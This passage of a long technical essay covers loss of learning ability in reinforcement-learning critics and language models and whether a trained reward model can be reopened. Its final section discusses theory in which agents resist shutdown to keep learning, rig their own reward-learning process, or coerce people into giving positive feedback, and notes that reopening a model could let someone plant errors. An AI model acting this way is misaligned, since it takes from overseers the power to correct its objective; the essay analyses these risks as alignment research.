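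Their second experiment suggests the opposite. Agents played ten games in sequence, for 20 million frames each, and then played all ten again. The agents kept their weights throughout, but Lyle and colleagues reset the optimizer and restarted the same cosine schedule at every change of game. On the second pass, agents without the hidden decay learned about as well as new networks. Standard Rainbow agents did badly, and normalisation layers alone were not enough to fix this.

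The schedule can't explain the difference, because every agent's step size returned to its peak at the start of each game. The length of the weights, however, was not reset. If a standard agent's weights had grown thirtyfold, its effective step size would have started the next game at 1/30 of a new network's initial value. The cosine schedule would then have reduced it to about 1/1,900 of that initial value by the end of the game.

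The two results are compatible because smaller steps help as the critic learns one game, but a new game requires large steps again. Within one game, the critic's targets change as the policy improves, but the remaining differences between actions get finer. A new game changes almost everything at once. The growth of the weights reduces the effective step size at roughly the right rate for the first game, but this decay continues into the next.

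The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a constant step size, since the agents that did well across ten games also decayed their step sizes within each one. The experimenters also restarted these agents' schedules whenever the game changed, an advantage most critics lack. A critic whose environment drifts gets no signal to restart unless an error-driven rule supplies one.

### Damage that a larger step size does not repair

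The most common unit in these networks, the ReLU, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative in every situation the critic is given, the unit always outputs zero and its weights get a gradient of zero, so a larger step size still leaves them unchanged. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader measure in common use, under which a unit is dormant if its average output, ignoring sign, is below a small threshold when divided by the average for its layer. A ReLU whose input is always positive is also a problem, because it just passes the input on and the network loses some of its ability to represent curves.

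Normalisation layers make hidden decay possible, but they can also help dead units recover. Lyle and colleagues show that if the layer comes just before the ReLU, a dead unit still gets a small gradient through its connection with the other units, and an optimizer such as Adam can enlarge that gradient enough to revive the unit.

A network can also lose rank, meaning its features become too similar. Engineers measure this with the features' singular values, which show how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach a chosen share of their sum. If the four singular values are 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1 and the share is 99%, the effective rank is 2. A commuter's critic with nearly identical features for rain and snow would have great difficulty learning different travel times for them.

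Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) provide good evidence in *SingularClip* that damage of this kind slows learning even when the weights don't grow. They built networks in which each weight matrix had a few singular values of 1 and the rest near 0.00001, then rescaled the matrices to a constant norm. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits perfectly. During training, error signals travel backwards through these matrices, and each matrix weakens any part of the signal that lies along a direction with a small singular value.

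Ordinary training can produce the same imbalance. Kastner and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of random-label tasks and found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially in every layer but the last. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network with weights of fixed length, the time to learn a new task that depends on the weakest directions grows at least as fast as the logarithm of this ratio. Raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles this minimum time. A larger step size is a poor remedy because it also enlarges the steps in the strong directions, which could become unstable before the network has learned in the weak ones.

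Researchers still disagree about which kinds of damage cause the loss of plasticity and which only accompany it. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), the share of dormant units grew over 400 million steps in agents trained with ordinary Adam. It grew faster after 200 to 300 million steps, just as the agents' scores declined. Two methods that reset parts of the network kept the share nearly flat. But the weights also grew more in the declining agents, so hidden decay may have contributed. Klein and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether dormant units are a main cause or a symptom.

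Even a stable target doesn't fully prevent a network from losing plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that language models lose it when trained on data that doesn't change, although larger models lose it later.

### When new data lose their influence

A critic can also respond less and less to new experience even when nothing is wrong with its step size or network. Many critics train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analyse a critic that fits its whole buffer after every episode. When the next episode arrives, the old data produce no net gradient, because the critic already fits them as well as it can. The new episode is one of k in the buffer, so its gradient gets a weight of 1/k, the same weight a running average gives its kth observation. This happens whatever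 the step size is.

The formula's second term covers changes in the critic's own later estimates. It disappears only at the last step of an episode, where there are no later estimates. At earlier steps, moving targets can keep the total gradient large, so the 1/k result applies to the influence of new data, not to the size of the total gradient.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues drew recent samples more often, using weights that fell linearly with age. This raised average scores by 13.7% to 30.1%, depending on the test. Favouring old samples instead gave smaller gradients and lower scores than drawing all samples equally. Raising the step size would speed up the response to old and new data alike, but new data would still make up the same small share of the samples drawn.

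### Early loss is hard to recover

The damage matters most near the start of training. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to control simulated robots from images. Slightly altering the images during training, a standard technique, kept many more of the critic's units active and greatly improved the agents' scores. It made little difference to the share of active units in the policy or in the image-processing part of the network, which suggests the critic was the bottleneck.

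Ma and colleagues could stop altering the images without harm once the critic had recovered from its early loss of plasticity. But if they started altering them only after the critic had lost much of its plasticity, the agent didn't recover. Their explanation is that a critic's first targets do the most damage because they come from its own poor estimates and change rapidly. A critic that can no longer learn from new data then never improves its estimates enough to recover.

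They call this early loss irrecoverable, but another of their experiments shows that the word is too strong. After a million steps without altered images, they introduced the alterations and also gave the critic a plasticity injection. This technique freezes the critic's output layers and adds new ones:

new estimate = old layers (frozen) + new layers (trainable) − copy of the new layers (frozen)

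The last two terms cancel at first, so the estimates don't change abruptly. The agent improved markedly with the injection, which suggests that new weights could learn from the same better data that had not helped the old ones.

It also helps to update the critic less often at first. Ma and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run. It scored 579 with one update for every two steps throughout, and 417 with two updates per step throughout. It scored 784 when they started at the lower rate and switched to the higher one after the share of active units levelled off.

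Bordne and Biedenkapp found that in noisy environments, too, the critic loses plasticity fastest early in training. They added noise to the sensor readings or the actions of simulated robots, and in some runs reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. Averaged over three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with sensor noise but not with action noise. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity when a four-legged robot had to run, but on the easiest task critics stayed more plastic with noise than without it.

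A reset replaces large weights and damaged units, and also erases whatever the network learned from poor early data, so when a reset helps, we can't tell which of these was the problem. In the hardest setting that Bordne and Biedenkapp examined, the main failure was instead that the standard critic's estimates grew out of control, which a larger step size would probably have made worse.

### Critical learning periods

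In animals, a critical period is an early stage of life in which a temporary sensory problem does permanent harm. Kittens raised with one eye covered, for example, may never see well with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in an image classifier. They trained it first on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

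The step size decayed during this training, but Achille and colleagues found the same pattern with a constant step size. The critical period then lasted longer, which suggests that decay shortens the time available for a correction but is not why that time is limited.

Even with a constant step size, a network can stop learning because its weights grow or its units die. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) ruled out both causes in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*. They trained networks at a constant step size, with no ReLUs that could die and no normalisation layers. Each network had two parallel pathways. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 150 passes, the other learned every feature, and the blocked one never took over its share. A block of the same length after 750 passes had almost no effect. The timing mattered because training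 responds only to error, and once one pathway accounts for the data, little error is left to train the other.

How well a network recovers also depends on the kind of early mistake. Achille and colleagues' classifier recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or swapped labels. Training on pure noise did less lasting harm than training on blurred images, which had trained the network to ignore fine detail. If critics and reward models behave the same way, a wrong sign on the weight for length should be relatively easy to correct, because it resembles a swapped label. A network that had never learned to distinguish padding from useful detail would be harder to correct.

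### A test to tell the causes apart

An engineer can separate the causes by making copies of the critic, changing one more thing in each, and comparing how fast they learn. The copies can be trained on the task from Bordne and Biedenkapp's measure of plasticity. Each target is the critic's current output plus the sine of a random number, so critics of different ages start with about the same loss. A copy's score is the share of this loss that it removes. The engineer can compare these scores with that of a new network of the same design, trained at the step size the critic had early on.

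| Change to the copy | Likely cause if the copy now learns about as fast as a new network |
|---|---|
| None | Neither the step size nor the network: check the replay buffer and the targets |
| Step size back to its early value | The schedule had run down |
| Early step size, and the weights before each normalisation layer rescaled to their starting length | The weights had grown |
| Both of these, and a plasticity injection | Damage in the output layers |

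If none of these changes is enough, the damage is probably in earlier layers. If there are several causes at once, each change should recover part of the lost speed.

The second copy's step size should not exceed its early value, because a large enough step size would compensate for the growth of the weights and hide it. The engineer should check that rescaling the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, which happens only where normalisation layers cancel the rescaling. Each copy also needs a new optimizer, because Kastner and colleagues list Adam's outdated averages of past gradients as a separate cause of plasticity loss.

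Measuring the weights without running the test can mislead. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) notes that weight decay keeps shrinking the weights of dormant units because no gradient opposes it. Small weights may therefore mean that much of the network is inactive, even if the effective step size computed from the formula looks healthy.

A critic that passes this test can still generalise poorly from new data because of what it learned first. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this problem from an inability to fit new data, which is the only one of the two that the random targets reveal. To detect poor generalisation, the engineer would have to train the critic and a new network on the same recent experience and compare their errors on situations that neither had seen.

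### What this means for relying on decay

A falling step size doesn't guarantee that a critic is freezing. If an engineer halves the step size while weight decay halves the length of the weights, the effective step size doubles under plain gradient descent and stays the same under an optimizer that normalises gradients. Making the critic settle at a planned rate therefore requires controlling the length of the weights as well, or at least recording it. Freezing the critic completely also requires turning off weight decay.

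Raising the step size to its old value fully restores a critic's ability to learn only if the step-size schedule was the sole cause of the loss. The standard Atari agents got their full step size back at the start of every game and still learned poorly. If the weights have grown, the engineer can rescale them without changing any of the critic's estimates. Damaged layers need repair or replacement, and a critic with an overfull replay buffer needs a different way of sampling its data.

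Decay can also hide early damage, because a critic that lost its plasticity in the first weeks settles as smoothly as one that learned well. The best time to run the test is therefore before the step size starts to fall, while new output layers can still train at full speed.

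## Whether raising the step size again restores learning

If decay only shrinks the updates, an engineer can undo it by making the step size large again. The largest experiments on this question use language models rather than reward models. Developers usually build a reward model by giving a language model a final layer that outputs a score and training it on comparisons. Most language models have been through a full decay by then, so this training usually begins by raising the step size again.

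### Fine-tuning after decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with four step-size schedules. The first held the step size at 0.0003 for the rest of training after a short warm-up. The second held it there for most of the run and decayed it over roughly the last quarter. The other two were cosine and linear decay. Each decaying schedule had two versions, one ending at zero and one at a tenth of the peak, for a total of seven models of each size.

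They then fine-tuned every model on instructions paired with good answers, trying step sizes from 0.0000005 to 0.001. For each model they kept the step size that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares two answers. The final score averages AlpacaEval, a truthfulness test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

They repeated the experiment with mid-training, a second phase of pre-training on better data, and with a much longer run of 2 trillion tokens. For each setting, the table compares the models whose step size never decayed with the best model whose step size did.

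| Setting | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.062 higher | 0.8 points higher |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 0.102 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |
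| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 0.055 higher | 1.4 points higher |

The models without decay were worse before fine-tuning in all six settings and better after it. Yano and colleagues tried several step sizes in fine-tuning, so this result helps show whether raising the step size restores learning. If they had used only one small step size, the decayed models might have lagged only because their updates were too small. In the first two settings, the decayed models finished pre-training with a step size of zero or 0.00003, and ten of the twelve did best when fine-tuning raised it to 0.0001. They still lagged behind the undecayed models, which did best at 0.0003. Most of the decayed models did worse on AlpacaEval at step sizes above 0.0001.

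The effect is small. With 8 billion parameters, the undecayed model scored 55.0 and the decayed ones between 53.1 and 53.9. With 1 billion, it led by only 0.3 points, while the decayed models differed from one another by as much as a full point. At both sizes it led on AlpacaEval and truthfulness but trailed the best decayed model on MMLU, by 0.8 and 1.0 points. Yano and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the 0.3-point lead could easily be luck.

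The undecayed model came first in all six settings, each of which compared seven or eight schedules. If the schedule made no difference and the settings were independent, this would happen about once in 175,000 tries. The settings share tests and some data, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still a poor explanation for all six results together.

However, a decayed language model can clearly still learn. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates against a model that Yano and colleagues fine-tuned at the smallest step size. The decayed 8-billion-parameter models won 76% to 79% of these comparisons, and the undecayed one won 80%. Raising the step size therefore restored most of the ability to learn from instructions.

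### What mid-training adds

The cleanest comparison in the mid-training experiments is between two models pre-trained with a constant step size. During mid-training, one kept that step size and the other reduced it gradually to zero. The model with the decayed step size had the lower loss after mid-training, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.8 points lower at 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points lower at 8 billion.

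At the smaller size, the undecayed model did at least as well as the decayed one on all seven tests. At the larger size, its whole advantage came from grade-school mathematics, where it scored 54.7% and the decayed model 34.5%. On the other six tests, the decayed model averaged half a point higher. Yano and colleagues chose the fine-tuning step size by AlpacaEval alone, so the decayed model might have kept more of its mathematical ability with a different one.

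Most models whose step size had already decayed during pre-training did even worse. This is weak evidence about whether raising the step size again restores learning, because their step size started mid-training at a tenth of the peak and never rose. They therefore had less opportunity to learn from the better data.

### Sharpness

Yano and colleagues attribute their results to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. They define it as the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Moving a single weight a distance d from the bottom of a valley raises the loss by ½cd², where c is the second derivative. A move of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if c is 1 and 0.015 if c is 3. Fine-tuning moves the weights, so it should damage existing abilities more in a sharp region. Decay left the 1-billion-parameter models in regions two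 to three times as sharp as those reached without decay.

Simple gradient descent shows why decay could have this effect. In a valley with second derivative c, each step of size α multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − αc. If c is 1,000 and α is 0.01, that factor is −9, so the weight lands on the other side of the valley, nine times as far from the bottom. If α is 0.001, the factor is zero and the weight lands exactly on the bottom. A network can therefore settle into a narrow valley only after the step size has decayed enough. The same arithmetic suggests that raising the step size again would push the network out of the valley and undo whatever it had learned by settling there.

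*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a related picture, which it credits to Wen and colleagues, of a river running through a steep valley. At a large step size, a model moves along the river but stays high on the valley's sides. Decaying the step size lets it drop to the bottom, where its loss reflects how far it has come. If this picture is right, fine-tuning removes much of the extra loss of a model trained without decay, because the fine-tuning schedule also decays to zero.

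The direct evidence that sharpness is the explanation is weak. Across the seven 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The schedules also differ in the sum of their step sizes, which is about half as large for cosine and linear decay to zero as for a constant step size. This difference is probably not the whole explanation either, because the schedule that decayed only in the last quarter has at least 87% of the constant schedule's total, yet with 8 billion parameters it did no better than cosine or linear decay.

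If sharpness is the cause, training a decayed model at a large step size for long enough should move it back to a flatter region and fully restore its adaptability. Yano and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because they fine-tuned for only one pass through the data and the step size was falling for most of it.

### Weight decay and plasticity

Other choices in pre-training also affect how well a model learns later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the fraction αλ, where λ is a setting that developers usually leave at 0.1. The researchers trained groups of models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, changing only λ within each group, and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning, language understanding and safety tasks.

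In four of the five groups, reasoning after fine-tuning was best with a weight decay of λ = 1, ten times the usual value. The fifth group trained on seven times as much data per parameter, and its best value was 0.3. That group shows the same reversal that Yano and colleagues found. The model with λ = 0.1 had the lowest loss before fine-tuning (2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1) but did worst afterward.

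Han and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuning settings could explain the advantage. They fine-tuned four versions of one model on two reasoning datasets, with every combination of three step sizes, three weight-decay settings and three batch sizes. Across these 216 runs, stronger weight decay in pre-training still gave better results, both on average and when each version used its best settings.

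One explanation is that stronger weight decay keeps the weights shorter, which raises the effective step size. In layers where normalisation cancels the weights' length, that length settles in proportion to 1/√λ if training lasts long enough, so a tenfold increase in λ makes the effective step size about 3.2 times as large. The fine-tuning step sizes covered a sixfold range, so a model with weak weight decay could have compensated with a larger step size. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the best step size may lie above the range tested.

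They suggest that stronger weight decay helps because it makes information in the network easier to read out, reduces overfitting and lowers the rank of the matrices that control attention, but they acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The drop in rank also complicates the view that low rank is a form of damage, because setting λ to 1 roughly halved the rank of one kind of attention matrix and the models still learned better.

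### Forgetting

Developers who update a language model with new data often raise its step size. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studies this "re-warming" in a model of 410 million parameters. The rationale is that a vanishing step size makes learning inefficient. The paper contrasts re-warming with a simple earlier method meant to limit forgetting by lowering the step size each time new data arrive.

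*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that raising the step size and decaying it again helped models adapt to new data but also made them forget more of the old data. How quickly the step size rose made no apparent difference, whether it jumped at once or increased over the first 2% of the run. The paper tested replay, which mixes old data in with the new, as a way to reduce forgetting. It also proposed "infinite" schedules, which avoid raising the step size again.

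A high step size can cause forgetting even when it has been high from the start. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, models trained with a constant step size learned mathematics best when all of it came at the end, but these models also had the highest loss on the original web text. Spreading the mathematics out and mixing it with web text preserved more of the old knowledge.

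A reward model would face the same trade-off. Suppose a developer raises its step size and trains it only on comparisons that correct its preference for length. The network shares weights between preferences, so it may also get worse at recognising harmful answers. Mixing in the earlier comparisons should help if the developer first removes those that taught the model to prefer length.

A component that keeps a large step size is also more exposed to bad data. Luo and colleagues also trained a model at a constant step size on data sorted from best to worst, and its loss on high-quality text tended to rise as the data got worse. Decaying the step size would have limited this harm, although it wastes good data that arrives late.

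Luo and colleagues average the last few saved copies of a model instead of decaying the step size, which makes it easier to resume learning later. When they sorted the data and added a second phase of better data, a constant step size with averaging scored 1.2 points higher than random order with the usual decay. The average gives developers a settled model to use, while the latest copy keeps its full step size. Developers who do decay the step size can get a similar benefit by saving a copy beforehand. If they find a mistake later, they can resume training from that copy, which never settled into a narrow valley of the loss.

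### Data that leave a mistake alone

A larger step size helps only if the new data contradict the mistake. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this in four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. Another language model classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

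Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, set the models' stances quickly. In one model, neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to their peak within the first 9% of fine-tuning. Later training on two popular sets of human and AI preferences usually changed the stances little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance, which probably explains the small effect. The tiny reward model has the same problem if the two answers in every comparison are equally long. The push on w is then zero, so no step size can change w.

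They then created 9,453 pairs of answers taking opposite stances and trained models to prefer one side. The results depended on the method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When used to train a 3-billion-parameter model to prefer answers opposing abortion, DPO raised opposition by 90 percentage points. PPO, used here with a learned reward model, raised it by 1 point, and SimPO had no effect.

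Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed more change. But they did not vary the step size within any method. It was 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for PPO and SimPO, a twentyfold difference that could explain part of the contrast. It can't explain all of it, because in another of their models PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points at the same small step size. The step size also probably doesn't explain the weak effect of the ordinary preference data, because DPO also changed stances only slightly on those data despite its much larger step size, which was half that of supervised fine-tuning.

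### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether a mistake deliberately trained into a reward model can later be removed. Fine-tuning scores mostly measure how well a model learns new skills, which may be easier than unlearning a wrong preference. The experiments with opposite stances are closer to such a test, but they train policies and don't vary the earlier step-size decay.

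A direct test would train a language model as a reward model on comparisons with one planted error. When two answers differed only in length, the longer one would win 73% of the time, and all other comparisons would be correct. Once the model had learned this preference at a constant step size, the researchers would make four copies and train each on the same number of additional comparisons with the same error. One copy would keep the original step size, and the other three would have theirs decayed to a third of it, a tenth of it and zero. A fifth copy would also keep the original step size but stop early, when the sum of its steps matched the sum for the copy whose step size decayed to zero.

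The researchers would then reverse the error, so that the shorter answer won 73% of the time, and train every copy at five step sizes, from a hundredth to three times the original. They would count the comparisons each copy needed before it scored concise answers above padded ones on new prompts, and measure how much accuracy it lost on its other preferences. They would also repeat some runs with the weights rescaled to a common length, where normalisation allows, to check for differences in the effective step size.

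As a baseline, the single-weight model at a step size of 0.01 needs about 300 comparisons to bring w from +1 to 0, whatever schedule it followed before, because the weight does not store the schedule. If the copies of the real network also learned equally fast at equal step sizes, decay would only have shrunk the updates. Decay would have changed the network itself if the decayed copies needed more comparisons even at their best step size, or lost more of their other preferences while making the same correction.

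The experiment should also include a new reward model, built from the original language model and trained on all the comparisons with the length labels corrected. If correcting the old model took as much training as building the new one, or left it less accurate, developers would do better to start again. Five repeats of every combination of copy and step size would take 125 correction runs, each far shorter than the pre-training runs that Yano and colleagues compared. The repeats matter because the differences in their experiments were only about a point.

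## Who should be able to reopen a learned objective

If raising the step size can remove a planted error from a reward model, it can also help someone plant one, and whoever can change the model's scores decides what the policy learns to do.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about how open to change a learned objective should be. Some worry that an agent that can affect its own learning process will steer it. Others worry more that an objective learned from limited data will be wrong in some situations, and that people will need to correct it.

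### When an agent can steer what it learns

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) observed that an agent that updates its values is "selecting the values that it will come to possess". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalized the problem by treating a learning process as a rule that takes everything the agent has done and seen and returns probabilities for the possible reward functions. The agent knows the rule and tries to score well on whichever function it ends up with.

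In their main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first parent's answer decides the career. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who knows this can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

Now suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. Asking the father would have scored higher under either function, 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor, so the child accepts a certain loss of reward in order to be judged by the easier standard.

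Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the expected reward function, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so learning means discovering those facts. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on the parents.

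| What the child knows | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | No | No |

In the middle case, asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, so the child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice still decides the career.

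Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess agent plays. The agent normally earns reward if its own colour wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if its own colour loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the final reward function favours white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

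Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each move gave a reward of −0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked one of them, its objective was an even mix of two reward functions. It learned to avoid the parents and go straight for the money, for an expected reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward function, this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The agent's value estimates settled because they used a step size of 1/n, but the resulting policy avoided learning the correct objective. Decaying a critic's step size gives no protection if the agent can still affect the objective.

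An agent cannot influence a frozen objective. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself. The third instruction is to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. This process is also uninfluenceable, and it lets the agent keep learning, but programmers would have to define the hypothetical situation precisely.

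A hard freeze resembles the first envelope, provided the policy did not influence the earlier data. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Keeping the power to correct a reward model therefore means accepting some risk of rigging.

The risk is smaller in ordinary policy training, which scores each answer with the current reward model and does not reward the policy for changing later scores. The risk grows if an agent plans over long periods while its reward model keeps learning from the results.

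### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the main formal argument for an objective that stays uncertain. A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot plans to make every answer longer. The plan is worth +10 if the person likes long answers and −10 if they like short ones, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 70% confident that the person likes long answers, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Asking first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because a person who never errs will stop the plan if they like short answers.

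| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot that favours its plan gains from asking a person only if the robot is more likely than the person to be wrong. That can be a sensible rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so an overconfident robot will ignore people it should listen to.

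For a robot whose belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of asking over the best alternative:

advantage = σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction)

Here, s measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's true value, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and only the loss from being overruled remains.

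Adding artificial uncertainty is a poor remedy. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was less certain than its evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it stops being useful.

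### The problem of fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into a general objection.

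For example, suppose an agent considers three objectives equally likely, and an outcome that is good for one is worthless for the others. The agent could score 10 on the right objective, and people working without it could score 6. Guessing is worth 3.3 on average, so letting people shut it down, which is worth 6, is better than guessing. The agent can do better still by watching people until it knows which objective is right and then scoring 10, as long as watching lowers its score by less than 4. To do this it must stay switched on, so an agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

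Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. If the agent couldn't learn from any observation which objective is right, people could teach it nothing, and it would maximise the average of the three, which acts as a fixed objective. If the right objective was never among the three, further learning only makes the agent more confident in a wrong one.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a debate on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell argued that a learner with a broad enough set of initial possibilities should never become certain of something false, and that it would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. He added that even if the set left out the true objective, one that differed from it by 0.1% would probably serve people better than their own unaided efforts.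 Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops asking, even if it is still uncertain, when the drawbacks of gathering more evidence outweigh the benefits. He expects it to stop far from what people value under any learning rule that people now know how to write.

According to the essay, the crux is whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that it can't correct. Reward models give some reason to think it can. The tiny reward model can't represent a preference for 500-word answers, whatever data it is trained on, and Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models have similar limits. These limits don't show that the remaining errors are as dangerous as Yudkowsky expects, but policy training can magnify a fault, as it did with length under PARED's frozen reward.

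### Certainty and the 1/n schedule

The Kalman filter suggests a connection between step sizes and the off-switch argument, which doesn't itself involve step sizes. When the target doesn't move, the filter's step size falls roughly as 1/n because its uncertainty does, so a shrinking step size amounts to growing certainty. The connection is an inference from the formula, not an established result about reward models.

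Suppose a robot estimates a plan's value from independent observations that have a standard deviation of 1 and an average that stays at 1. Suppose also that the person who controls the off switch never makes a mistake.

| Observations so far | Next step size | Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.1 | less than 10⁻²⁵ |

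After 100 observations, the robot would do better to act without asking even if the person wrongly stopped a good plan only once in a million times.

This certainty is justified only if the learner's assumptions are right. Suppose the tiny reward model learns w = +1 from 10,000 comparisons by people who like length, but w = −1 would suit its actual users. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard error is about 0.023, so −1 is almost 90 standard errors from the estimate. The learner would treat −1 as practically impossible although nobody had asked those users, and more comparisons from the original group would only increase its certainty.

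A small step size is equivalent to certainty only when uncertainty sets the step size. If an engineer lowers the step size on a schedule, the reward model responds to new evidence as weakly as a learner that is certain, but the schedule gives the policy no reason to resist correction. The engineer can raise the step size again. An agent that plans to achieve its current objective, however, may try to stop the engineer from doing so.

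### Byrnes on values that keep updating

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, separates a fixed source of reward from the values an agent learns from it. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate drives and rewards, and a "Learning Subsystem", more than 90% of the brain by volume, which learns from scratch during life. Hunger is an innate drive, while wanting to get out of debt is learned.

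In an AI built this way, programmers would write the reward function, and a critic would learn from it which plans are good. The agent would choose plans by the critic's current estimates, so those estimates would act as its values. Freezing the critic would therefore freeze the agent's values, even if the reward function later changed.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that continuing these updates and stopping them are both dangerous. Continued updates bring the agent's values closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes a proposal to let a neural network adapt the reward under the user's guidance, and objects that if human feedback counts as reward, an agent can score well by forcing people to give positive feedback.

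If the updates stop, the agent's values may depend on accidents of early training. Those values also rest on concepts such as "human flourishing", which may have no clear meaning in situations unlike any the agent has met. People can consult their social instincts about a new case, but an agent with frozen values would have nothing comparable to check against.

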